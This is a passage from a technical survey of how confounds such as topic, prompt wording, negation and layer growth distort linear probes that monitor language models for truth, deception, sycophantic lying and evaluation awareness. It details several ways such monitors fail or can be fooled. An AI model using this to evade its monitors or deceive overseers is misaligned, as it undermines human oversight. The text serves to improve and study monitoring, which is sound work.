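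Its measure is recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on a dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%. The best probe overall recovered 92.8% on average. It was a difference-in-means probe from layer 21 of 40, trained on questions about the topics of encyclopedia entries. From layer 13 onward, 36% of all probes recovered more than 80%. These figures are higher than plain accuracy would be. For example, if the best probe trained on a dataset scores 90%, guessing between two answers is 50% accurate but recovers 56%.

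Grouped PCA did significantly better than ordinary PCA, but grouping made less difference to logistic regression. The PCA result is what we would expect from the algebra. However, the comparison is weak evidence about monitors, because on 16 of the 18 datasets a probe counted as correct if it scored the true answer above a false answer to the same question. As in pair ranking, anything the question adds to both scores cancels out.

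Linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference in means for the spread of the activations, did worst of the eight methods. It beat difference-in-means on the dataset it was trained on but did worse on others. The advantage of raw activations in the two-entry example comes from the same kind of adjustment, and an adjustment learned from one set of topics may not suit another. However, scoring within questions would also have hidden any benefit from ignoring topic.

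Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, report averages for methods with and without contrast pairs. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. They fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They scored each probe by the share it recovered of the AUROC gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and one trained on Alice's right answers.

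| Method | Without contrast pairs | With contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Subtraction may not have caused these modest gains. The paired probes received both activations concatenated into one vector. A linear probe can reproduce the subtraction by giving the two halves opposite weights, but it doesn't have to. The paired probes also used activations from the answer token instead of the last token of the prompt, so they had different information. A comparison that changes only the subtraction, and then scores single prompts against one threshold, would be more relevant to monitoring.

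### What differs inside the pair

Subtraction keeps everything that changes along with the concept. In question-and-answer pairs, the true answer is often the one people are more likely to write, so a truth probe may detect likelihood. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested this on TruthfulQA, a dataset whose false answers include common misconceptions. Of the probes that recovered more than 80% of accuracy elsewhere, 94.6% appeared to measure more than likelihood.

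Deception probes have a harder version of this problem, because researchers often create the deception with an instruction. Suppose they pair each of many facts with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive. The difference in means is

$$w = \delta + (v_{\text{deceive}} - v_{\text{honest}}),$$

where the two $v$ vectors contain whatever the instructions add to the activations apart from the intention to deceive. The facts cancel. The difference in wording is the same in every pair, so adding more facts does not average it out.

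Natarajan and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. In their training data, a model gives the same factual statement after a system prompt (the instructions before a conversation) telling it to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement was true. They trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, sets of facts, layers and selections of tokens. On Gemma 2 9B, the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the selection of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompt explained 71.0%.

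The small share for facts is consistent with their canceling out. Natarajan and colleagues explain the large share for system prompts by saying that different instructions elicit different kinds of deceptive intent, which the probes detect. But system prompts would also have a large share if the probes responded to the instructions' wording. Some of the paper's other results support the intent explanation. The researchers built probes for 16 kinds of deception and tested them on synthetic examples whose instructions were worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 of the 16 kinds, although it ranked among the top three for only 8. Meaning therefore probably accounts for part of the 70.6%, but an analysis of variance can't separate it from wording.

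*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolates the effect of wording on probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Noël wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 combinations in ten models. Directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framings. A single task recovered a framing's direction almost exactly, with a cosine of 0.99.

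Pairing removed the effect of the tasks so thoroughly that adding more tasks made no difference, but most of what remained depended on the framing. Only 27.3% of the variation in direction was common to all framings. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use framing reversed the correlation between model size and probe score, from +0.94 to −0.82.

Matching paired prompts on style, length and topic addresses those three confounds, but the words that mark one prompt as a test still differ within each pair. This casts doubt on a common defense of paired data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, builds its probe from 16 pairs matched in this way and concludes that the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Whether the differences in wording average out depends on how varied the 16 framings are.

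### Minimal-edit pairs and their conditions

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, sets out when paired texts can isolate a concept. Each minimal-edit pair consists of a text and an edited version, such as a letter and a more respectful version of it. The edit should mainly change the concept and keep topic, length, style and other properties as similar as feasible. Because real edits also change some of these properties, Sood also assumes that the concept is the dominant systematic change across many pairs and that incidental changes average out.

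Sood applies PCA to the activation differences and keeps a few leading directions, typically between 1 and 10, as the columns of a matrix $U$. Any activation then splits into

$$h = Uz + r, \qquad z = U^{\top} h,$$

where $z$ measures the concept and $r$ is the rest. Before anyone uses $z$, Sood proposes checks that can lead to the verdict that no clean subspace exists for this concept and model.

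| Check | What the researcher computes |
|---|---|
| Low rank | How much of the variation in the differences a few directions explain |
| Split-half stability | The angle between subspaces from two random halves of the pairs |
| Context stability | The angle between subspaces from different templates or domains |
| Alignment | Whether movement along $U$ tracks human or model ratings of the concept |
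| Entanglement | Whether movement along $U$ tracks changes in length, sentiment or other concepts |

Sood proposes these checks without trying them on data, but Noël's results suggest which ones matter. Directions from a single pair of framings would pass the split-half check almost perfectly and fail the context check. The entanglement check tests for correlations across pairs, so it can miss a confound that changes by the same amount in every pair. For example, if every respectful letter gains exactly one "please", the number of added words doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything.

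The value of $z$ for a new text still includes whatever its topic contributes along $U$. To estimate how a concept affects an outcome, Sood predicts $z$ from $r$ and other known variables and uses only the residual. A monitor could try something similar with a single activation, since $r$ may contain information about the topic. In the two-entry example, predicting $z$ from $r$ with a linear regression and subtracting the prediction gives exactly the direction that logistic regression finds on raw activations, and raises AUROC on single statements from 0.80 to 0.93. This works because topic shifts $z$ and $r$ in a fixed proportion in the example, but a new topic in a real model might not.

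## When the confound changes how the concept is encoded

Subtracting the activations of paired prompts cancels whatever the question adds equally to both. But a feature of the question, such as its topic, can also change the difference between them, and subtraction keeps that change. If a model represents the contrast between "yes" and "no" differently after a question about money than after one about the weather, the pair difference still depends on the topic.

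### The term that survives

Suppose a researcher ends each of many movie reviews once with the label "positive" and once with "negative". Let $s$ be $+1$ for the ending "positive" and $-1$ for "negative". Let $t_i$ be $+1$ if review $i$ really is positive and $-1$ if it isn't, and let $b_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ depending on some irrelevant feature of the prompt. Leaving out noise, suppose the activation is

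$$h_{i,s} = \alpha_i + s\,(d + \beta t_i + \gamma b_i).$$

The fixed effect $\alpha_i$ includes whatever the irrelevant feature adds by itself. The vector $d$ is the effect of the ending. A statement is true when $s$ and $t_i$ have the same sign, so the term with $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to true statements and subtracts it from false ones. The term with $\gamma$ is an interaction, because the irrelevant feature changes the effect of the ending. Subtracting the two activations gives

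$$h_{i,+} - h_{i,-} = 2\,(d + \beta t_i + \gamma b_i).$$

Normalization then removes $d$ by subtracting the average activation for each ending. If half of the reviews are positive and half have the irrelevant feature, this leaves $2(\beta t_i + \gamma b_i)$. The irrelevant feature's own effect is gone, however large, but its interaction with the ending remains. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) derive a similar result in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* for features that a model combines with the ending.

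Repeating this kind of subtraction won't help, because the truth of a completed statement, like the confound, depends on the ending and the review together. A correction that made the effect of the ending the same for every review would therefore remove $\beta t_i$ along with $\gamma b_i$.

What a probe learns from the remaining two terms depends on how the researcher fits it. If $t$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are perpendicular, PCA finds whichever vector is longer. When $\beta$ has length 1, the probe classifies every review correctly if $\gamma$ has length 0.9, but if $\gamma$ has length 1.1, the probe detects only the irrelevant feature and its accuracy on sentiment is 50%.

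With labels, the researcher can use the difference in means between true and false statements, which is

$$w = 2\,(\beta + \rho\gamma),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $t$ and $b$ in the training data. If $\rho$ is zero, the interaction drops out of the direction. Suppose instead that $\rho$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ has length 1.5. The difference between the two members' scores is then proportional to $t_i + 1.8\,b_i$, so its sign always follows the irrelevant feature. The probe is right on 90% of pairs like those in the training data, on 50% if the correlation disappears, and on 10% if it reverses.

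Balancing the data prevents this, but only for features the researcher has thought of. Logistic regression does better in this example because $\beta$ predicts the label in every pair, while the irrelevant feature predicts it in only 90% of them, so the fit can ignore $\gamma$. With noise along $\beta$, the fit would give $\gamma$ some weight.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this happens in real models. They built contrast pairs for Chinchilla-70B by adding "positive" or "negative" to movie reviews, then appended "Banana" to both members of the pair for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both members for the other half. If the effects of the label and the appended word simply added, subtracting one member from the other would have canceled the word's effect.

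With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the prompts, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means (which sorts the data into two clusters) instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with high accuracy. The third method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), comes from Burns and colleagues and trains a probe to give probabilities that add up to 1 across a pair. Farquhar's team trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes identified the random word perfectly.

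The paper also proves that the CCS objective can't rule this out. For any yes-no feature of a question, a probe that outputs the feature's value for one member of the pair and the opposite value for the other achieves the best possible score, because its probabilities add up to 1 and are completely confident. The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can compute this output. In the equation above, a linear probe can do so only if $\gamma$ is nonzero, and the experiment suggests that it is nonzero.

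A more realistic version replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on movie reviews and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. A T5 model trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern, but it was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times in emphatic terms.

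Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could produce the same results by detecting whether the two labels in the prompt, Alice's and the final one, are the same word. The results therefore don't establish that the probes found a representation of what Alice believes. In the equation, this match is exactly the product $s\,b_i$. Detecting whether a word repeats an earlier one is obviously useful to a language model, so a large $\gamma$ is easy to explain here, though it's harder to explain for "Banana".

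In another experiment, the example answers in the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers for companies, while the other unsupervised methods remained accurate. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce this on three other models and found high accuracy throughout. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the sentiment was still in the activations.

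### The dispute over exclusive-ors

Some interpretability researchers at first found the "Banana" result hard to believe. The exclusive-or of two yes-no features is true when exactly one of them is true. If the features take values of $+1$ and $-1$, their product carries the same information, and the term $s\,b_i$ is such a product. If a model only represents each feature along its own direction, the four combinations form a rectangle with opposite corners in the same exclusive-or class, so no straight line separates the two classes. A linear probe can read the exclusive-or only if the model also gives the exclusive-or its own direction, and these researchers could not see why a model would do that for the word "Banana" and the label before it.

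A coauthor of the paper replied that such a direction might be useful, because later layers can linearly read any logical combination of two features if there are directions for both features and their exclusive-or. A skeptic tested the idea on Llama-2-13B with statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". The skeptic conceded the point after a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination with no evident meaning.

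In a control, the same researcher shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still read each word separately, but the probe for the exclusive-or reached at most 75% accuracy. A probe can reach 75% without any exclusive-or direction by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. The direction therefore seems to come from training and not from the architecture alone.

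Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model, using Amazon reviews prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes for the name and for the sentiment were each more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their exclusive-or was at most 75% accurate, depending on the layer. The researcher called the result preliminary, and it isn't evidence of an exclusive-or direction, because a probe can reach 75% without one.

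Interference best fits both results. A model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present. For example, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens, so a head that retrieves information about two features will retrieve less about each when both are present. Each feature's representation then shifts with the other, and a linear probe can detect even a small shift if it is consistent. On this account, a probe could detect the exclusive-or even if the model doesn't use it, and the size of the shift would vary from case to case.

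Interference should usually be weak, as it was in the Llama-2 experiment. The separate words appeared in the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. Weak interference may be why ordinary probes often work on new data. For example, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on those beginning with "Bob:". Interference is a bigger problem for contrast pairs because subtraction and normalization remove the separate effects, which are the largest, and leave only interactions with the ending, of which truth is one.

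### Normalizing within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair and sorts these averages into clusters. It then normalizes the "positive" and "negative" activations separately within each cluster. In the equation above, averaging the pair cancels every term with $s$ and leaves $\alpha_i$, where the random word has its own large effect. "Banana" and "Shed" prompts should therefore land in different clusters. For a review in cluster $c$, the normalized difference, ignoring changes of scale, is

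$$2\,[\beta (t_i - \bar t_c) + \gamma (b_i - \bar b_c)],$$

where $\bar t_c$ and $\bar b_c$ are averages over the cluster. If every prompt in the cluster has the same random word, $b_i$ equals $\bar b_c$ and the interaction disappears. An economist would do something similar by comparing each worker's raise with the average raise in the same industry instead of the whole economy.

Mistral-7B gave these average accuracies on movie reviews. The probes saw cluster-normalized data only in training; the test data had ordinary normalization.

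| Distraction and method | Ordinary normalization | Within clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The method recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the four rows, although it stays below the supervised probe. It also fails if the clusters separate the reviews by the right answer, because $t_i$ then equals $\bar t_c$ and normalization removes the truth signal too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the pair averages contain no information about the answer, which they say seems to hold in practice. For movie reviews this is not obvious, because both members of a pair contain the same review and a model may well represent the review's sentiment before reaching the label.

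The same paper tests a case where clustering doesn't help. When the prompt asked the model to judge claims literally and avoid common myths, PCA's accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.79, with or without cluster normalization. All the claims in a dataset received the same instruction, so the clusters had nothing to separate. The instruction seems to have changed the truth signal itself.

### The 2026 tests of unsupervised elicitation

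Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on less artificial distractions, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. In one dataset, the model compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem. They changed the prompt to favor one solution at random and measured how much accuracy fell.

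| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's stated answer agrees with one solution | A drop of more than 10 percentage points for most methods |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points for most methods |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points for most methods |

The algebra predicts this pattern if the professor's opinion has a large $\gamma$ and grammatical tense has a small one. Canavan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that an opinion is more salient to the model than tense, but they didn't measure salience separately.

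Another dataset contained politicians' statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, every method's predictions agreed more with the political leaning labels than with the correctness labels, except for probes that combined many principal components. Some of the methods that failed prompt the model without using its activations, so subtraction can't be the whole cause. The model's answers may also follow the more prominent feature.

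Cluster normalization did not appreciably improve PCA or CCS when the prompt included the professor's answer. This may be because the answer is a different number in each problem, so there is no common word by which to group the pair averages, unlike with "Banana" and "Shed".

When the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, a CCS probe separated the examples by dataset. Both members of a pair come from the same dataset, so subtraction would have removed this difference if effects were additive.

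The other result doesn't fit the simple equation. If every solution in the training data is wrong, $t_i$ never varies, so normalization should remove the truth signal. Yet PCA and CCS probes trained only on wrong solutions did as well as those trained on balanced data, or better. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as expected. Perhaps $t_i$ is a matter of degree, and a blatantly wrong solution produces a stronger signal than a subtly wrong one. Differences among wrong solutions would then still lie along $\beta$, and normalization would leave them in place. But unless correct solutions vary less, this wouldn't explain why probes trained on them did worse.

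One-sided data matter for monitoring because real logs contain few attacks. When 99% or 100% of the computer command sequences in the training data were safe, only one method detected malicious sequences with an AUROC above 0.75. It ignored those training sequences and trained a probe on labeled comparisons of numbers, reaching 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure of this kind would go unnoticed where nobody has correct labels.

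### Truth directions that differ by task

So far the confound has changed the effect of the ending. It can also change how a model represents truth itself. Take a true and a false statement with the same value of $b$, and suppose that their difference is

$$h_{\text{true}} - h_{\text{false}} = 2\,(\beta + \eta\, b).$$

Here $\beta$ is the part of the truth vector that stays the same and $\eta$ is the part that reverses with $b$. If $b$ is $+1$ throughout the training data, the probe's direction is $\beta + \eta$, and no subtraction within the pairs can split it. On statements where $b$ is $-1$, a true statement outscores its false partner by

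$$2\,(\beta + \eta)\cdot(\beta - \eta) = 2\,(\lVert\beta\rVert^2 - \lVert\eta\rVert^2).$$

When $\eta$ is longer than $\beta$, this is negative, and the probe ranks false statements above true ones. Cluster normalization does not fix this problem, as Laurito and colleagues note, because it removes only interactions with the ending.

Negation is a clear example. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements containing "not". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on statements without "not" from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, which means they scored the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. The probes began to work on both kinds of statement in the middle layers.

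The sizes of the two parts follow the formula. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and the direction that doesn't reverse explained about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. Testing only statements without "not" doesn't reveal this split or how it changes across layers.

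An engineer who knows about the confound can model it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method by Bürger and colleagues that requires two labels for each statement, one for whether it is true and one for whether it is negated. The method fits a direction for each label and classifies a statement from its projections onto both. The training data must include true and false examples of both negated and non-negated statements, and the method cannot correct for unlabeled features.

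Changing the task can change the truth vector, as negation can. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect whether a model's answers were correct. Classifiers trained on different tasks had little in common and did not transfer between tasks. Using mixtures of probes and tasks did not solve the problem.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) present opposing evidence in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. The probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed on a dataset where the user asks for false statements,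 so that true ones violate the user's expectation. A single probe trained on all of these datasets did well on every one.

Their analysis also implies that low cosine similarity between two probes is weak evidence that a model represents truth in two different ways. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can have a low cosine because they differ along other directions, which hardly affect their scores. Ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it accounted for 98%. The transfer failure that Azizian and colleagues observed is stronger evidence, though they studied the correctness of a model's own answers rather than the truth of statements supplied to it.

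Both findings are possible if each task $j$ has its own truth vector $\beta + \eta_j$, where $\beta$ is shared across tasks and $\eta_j$ is specific to task $j$. A probe trained on task 1 transfers to task 2 when $\beta$ is large compared with $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Training on many tasks averages the $\eta_j$, and this average shrinks relative to $\beta$ if they point in unrelated directions. That would explain why the joint probe succeeds. Because its training data included sycophantic lies, its success shows that one direction can serve all these datasets, but not that an engineer without examples of sycophancy would have found that direction.

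The truth vector also varies within a given task. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on plain statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Probes also transferred less well to harder tasks. A probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Longer lists also make the statements longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

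Further training can also change a model's truth vectors. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the version trained for chat. Pairing true and false statements would remove their shared topic in either version, but the resulting probe would still miss many of the chat model's sycophantic lies.

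## Subtracting one layer from another

A live request usually has no matched partner, but a monitor can subtract an earlier layer's activation from a later one's within a single run of the model. If both layers contain the topic and only the later one contains the concept, the topic should cancel.

### What a layer difference contains

In the standard architecture each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so

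$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{l+1} - h_l = f_l(h_l).$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stream carried past the layer and leaves the layer's own output. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this subtraction to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It isolates one layer's update and scales it down when the model's attention becomes unusually diffuse.

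However, the layer computed its output from $h_l$, which contains the topic. To see how much topic the output contains, add a small topic vector $a$ to the state. The output changes by approximately

$$f_l(h_l + a) - f_l(h_l) \approx J_l\, a,$$

where the matrix $J_l$ holds the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. The topic cancels along the probe direction $w$ only if $w \cdot J_l a = 0$. Either the layer doesn't respond to the topic, or its response is perpendicular to $w$. An engineer can check this by adding a small multiple of $a$ to the state and rerunning the layer.

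Across two layers, the topic's contribution to the difference is

$$J_l\, a + J_{l+1}\, a + J_{l+1} J_l\, a.$$

The last term is a relay, in which the first layer reads the topic and writes to some other direction, and the second layer reads that direction and may write to $w$. Over $k$ layers there are $2^k - 1$ terms, including the relays, and their sum has to be zero along $w$. Relays may matter less in the second half of a network. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of later layers changed little.

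Suppose a probe's score contains 5 units of topic and 1 unit of concept. The next layer adds 0.5 units of concept and copies 10% of the topic.

| | Topic | Concept | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 5 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| After the layer | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 to 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |

The difference separates prompts with and without the concept much better than either activation does, but it still contains as much topic as concept. If half the prompts have this topic, and the concept is equally common with and without it, the AUROC is 0.75 on either layer and 0.875 on the difference (counting ties as half). If the layer copied 20% of the topic, the AUROC on the difference would fall back to 0.75. The concept signal also shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5, so any noise the layer adds is three times as large relative to the signal.

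The topic can affect the difference even if none of the layer's weights respond to it. Most current models rescale the state to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a strong topic shrinks everything else. If a state contained only 5 units of topic and 1 of concept, in perpendicular directions, the concept would reach the layer at a fifth of its strength without the topic. The effect is smaller in real states because they contain many other components. With another 20 units in a third perpendicular direction, the topic weakens the concept by only 3%.

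The matrix $J_l$ may also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) ran OLMo-2 models on a question without its instruction and copied in activations from the end of the instruction. Copying from two layers at once often improved the correct answer's rank by more than the sum of the improvements from copying each one separately. A linear probe could still identify the task from these activations with more than 98% accuracy. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early representation of a task selects which pathways the later layers use. If the representation of a topic does the same, a layer could add 0.5 units of concept for one topic and 0.1 for another, and no subtraction would make those amounts equal.

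### Changing weights and dependence on the past

Economists have a model for traits whose importance changes over time. In earnings studies, Bai (2009), in *Panel Data Models with Interactive Fixed Effects*, gives motivation, persistence and diligence as examples of unobserved traits that affect pay. With a single trait the model is

$$Y_{it} = \delta D_{it} + \lambda_i F_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

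where $\lambda_i$ is the worker's trait and $F_t$ is its weight in year $t$. As *Double Machine Learning with High-dimensional Interactive Fixed Effects* (2026) notes, this reduces to an ordinary fixed effect when the weight is constant. In the layer example the trait is 5 and its weight rises from 1 to 1.1, so a first difference leaves 0.5.

Bai's estimator allows for such weights, but its guarantees require many units and many periods. The method might transfer to a language model, which can supply thousands of prompts as units and dozens of layers as periods. Confounds the engineer can measure, such as prompt length, can be handled more simply. *Theory and methods of panel data models with interactive effects* (2014) lets the weight of a known, fixed trait, such as education, change from period to period. The equivalent for a probe is to record each prompt's length and estimate its effect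 separately at every layer.

The residual stream resembles another economic model even more closely, in which last year's outcome helps determine this year's:

$$Y_{it} = \rho\, Y_{i,t-1} + u_i + \delta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

*Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) derives the error that group demeaning causes here. If the number of years is fixed, adding more workers doesn't remove the error. It arises because a worker's average covers all years, so subtracting it lets later events affect earlier measurements. Subtracting each prompt's average over layers would cause the same problem. Suppose the concept's score is 0 in the first five of ten layers and 1 in the last five. After subtracting the average of 0.5, the first five layers score −0.5, so a probe could detect the concept in layers where the model hasn't computed it yet.

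*Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection* (2023) shows that the error can occur even when the regression doesn't explicitly include the past outcome, and that its size is inversely proportional to the number of periods, so it would be small with 80 layers. But such results usually depend on old shocks fading, and the residual stream carries them forward in full.

Subtracting only an earlier layer avoids this leak, but it ignores how the earlier state affects the later one, which can cause more error than the leak. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) studies fixed-effects models that leave out past outcomes. In all of its simulations, the resulting bias was larger than Nickell bias, even when treatment was random. The paper recommends controlling for past outcomes first, then correcting the smaller bias this creates.

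Controlling for the earlier layer's score means estimating its weight instead of fixing it at 1, as plain subtraction does. Suppose deceptive prompts outscore honest ones by 5 units in the earlier layer, entirely because of topic, and by 6 units in the later layer, with 5.5 due to topic and 0.5 due to deception. Plain subtraction gives an effect of 1, while subtracting 1.1 times the earlier gap gives the correct 0.5. An engineer could estimate the weight by regressing later scores on earlier scores among honest prompts. But if half of the variance in those earlier scores comes from features that the layer carries forward unchanged, the regression gives a weight of 1.05 and the estimated effect is 0.75.

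*A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment* (Ding and Li, 2019) compares the two approaches when the effect is positive. Assuming parallel trends overstates the effect if adjusting for the past outcome is correct, while adjusting for the past outcome understates it if parallel trends is correct. The two estimates therefore give a range for the effect as long as one of the assumptions holds. In the example with a weight of 1.05, neither assumption holds, and both estimates, 1 and 0.75, are too high.

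### Growth and rotation with depth

If the later layers multiply everything in the earlier state by $g$, the difference contains $g - 1$ times the confound. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured how the length of the residual stream grows in three models. The table shows how much of the earlier topic would be left after subtraction if the topic grew at the same rate.

| Model | Growth per layer | Topic left, one layer apart | Growth across the layers studied | Topic left, first to last |
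|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 11% | 4.3 | 330% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 8% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 33% | 4.4 | 340% |

In two of the three models, subtracting the first of these layers from the last would leave more than three times as much topic as the first layer contained. Subtracting neighboring layers leaves much less, but there is also less computation between them that could add the concept.

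Dividing each activation by its length removes topic from the difference only if the topic component grows in proportion to the stream. If that component stays constant while the stream grows by a factor of 4.4, the difference contains −77% of it, and topic lowers the probe's score instead of raising it.

There may be no single value of $g$ that suits all prompts. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* explains that a layer can match its output to the length of the stream only on average across tokens, so the output is too large when a token's stream is unusually short and too small when it is unusually long. In that paper's experiments, the stream in standard models also became up to 120 times longer than in versions designed to prevent growth.

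Some recent architectures change how layer outputs are combined. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes two of them. Attention Residuals replaces the running sum with a learned combination across depth, and Hyper-Connections splits the stream into several parallel ones that the model mixes. In such models $h_{l+1} - h_l$ is generally not the output of one layer, so a monitor would have to record that output directly.

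A feature can also rotate between layers. If a topic vector keeps its length but turns by an angle $\theta$, subtraction leaves a vector $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long as the original. A turn of only 26 degrees leaves 45% of the original length, and a probe trained on differences can use that remainder.

Poulis and colleagues compared truth probes trained at different layers. For simple factual statements, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while those from late layers pointed in similar ones. The directions converged less for arithmetic and other multi-step tasks. If an engineer applies a late-layer truth probe to both an early and a late layer, the early score may therefore measure something other than truth. Two late layers close to each other are a safer choice, at least for simple facts, but topic directions may not settle at the same depth as truth directions.

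### Parallel and perpendicular updates

Growth in length doesn't reveal how much of the topic a layer has copied. A state of length 10 that gains a perpendicular vector of length 4.6 reaches length 11, although nothing already in it has changed. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, separate these two kinds of change by writing each update as

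$$h_{l+1} = (1 + \alpha)\, h_l + \Delta_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{f_l(h_l)\cdot h_l}{\lVert h_l\rVert^2}.$$

The parallel part, $\alpha h_l$, rescales everything in the state, including the topic, while the perpendicular part, $\Delta_\perp$, changes the state's direction. He and colleagues consistently found a substantial parallel part across pretrained models. The difference between layers in these models therefore contains a scaled copy of the earlier state, including its confounds.

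One remedy is to subtract the parallel part as well. The earlier state has 5 units of topic and 1 of concept, in perpendicular directions. If an update adds 0.5 of each, $\alpha$ is 3/26, or about 0.115, and removing the parallel part leaves −0.08 units of topic and 0.38 of concept. This is a large improvement, but it depends on topic dominating the state. If the state has another 20 units in a third perpendicular direction, $\alpha$ falls to 0.007, and the remainder contains 0.46 units of topic and 0.49 of concept, nearly the same as in the original update. The remainder is perpendicular to the state as a whole, but it can still point partly along the topic direction.

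He and colleagues also tested how removing each part affects the model's performance. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by tens of thousands of points for the attention updates and by millions for the MLP updates. Removing the parallel part of the attention updates lowered average accuracy on seven tasks only from 61.6% to 59.2%, although changes to the parallel part of the MLP updates hurt performance more. The small drop in accuracy suggests that a monitor might lose little by discarding the parallel part of attention updates, but the experiments did not include probes for harm or deception.

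### Contrasting layers to improve answers

DoLa, a method for making a model's answers more factual, subtracts layers' predictions instead of their activations. It uses the model's output matrix to turn an early layer's activation into a probability for each possible next token. Among the tokens that the final layer makes reasonably likely, it then favors those with a high value of

$$\log q_{\text{final}}(x) - \log q_{\text{early}}(x).$$

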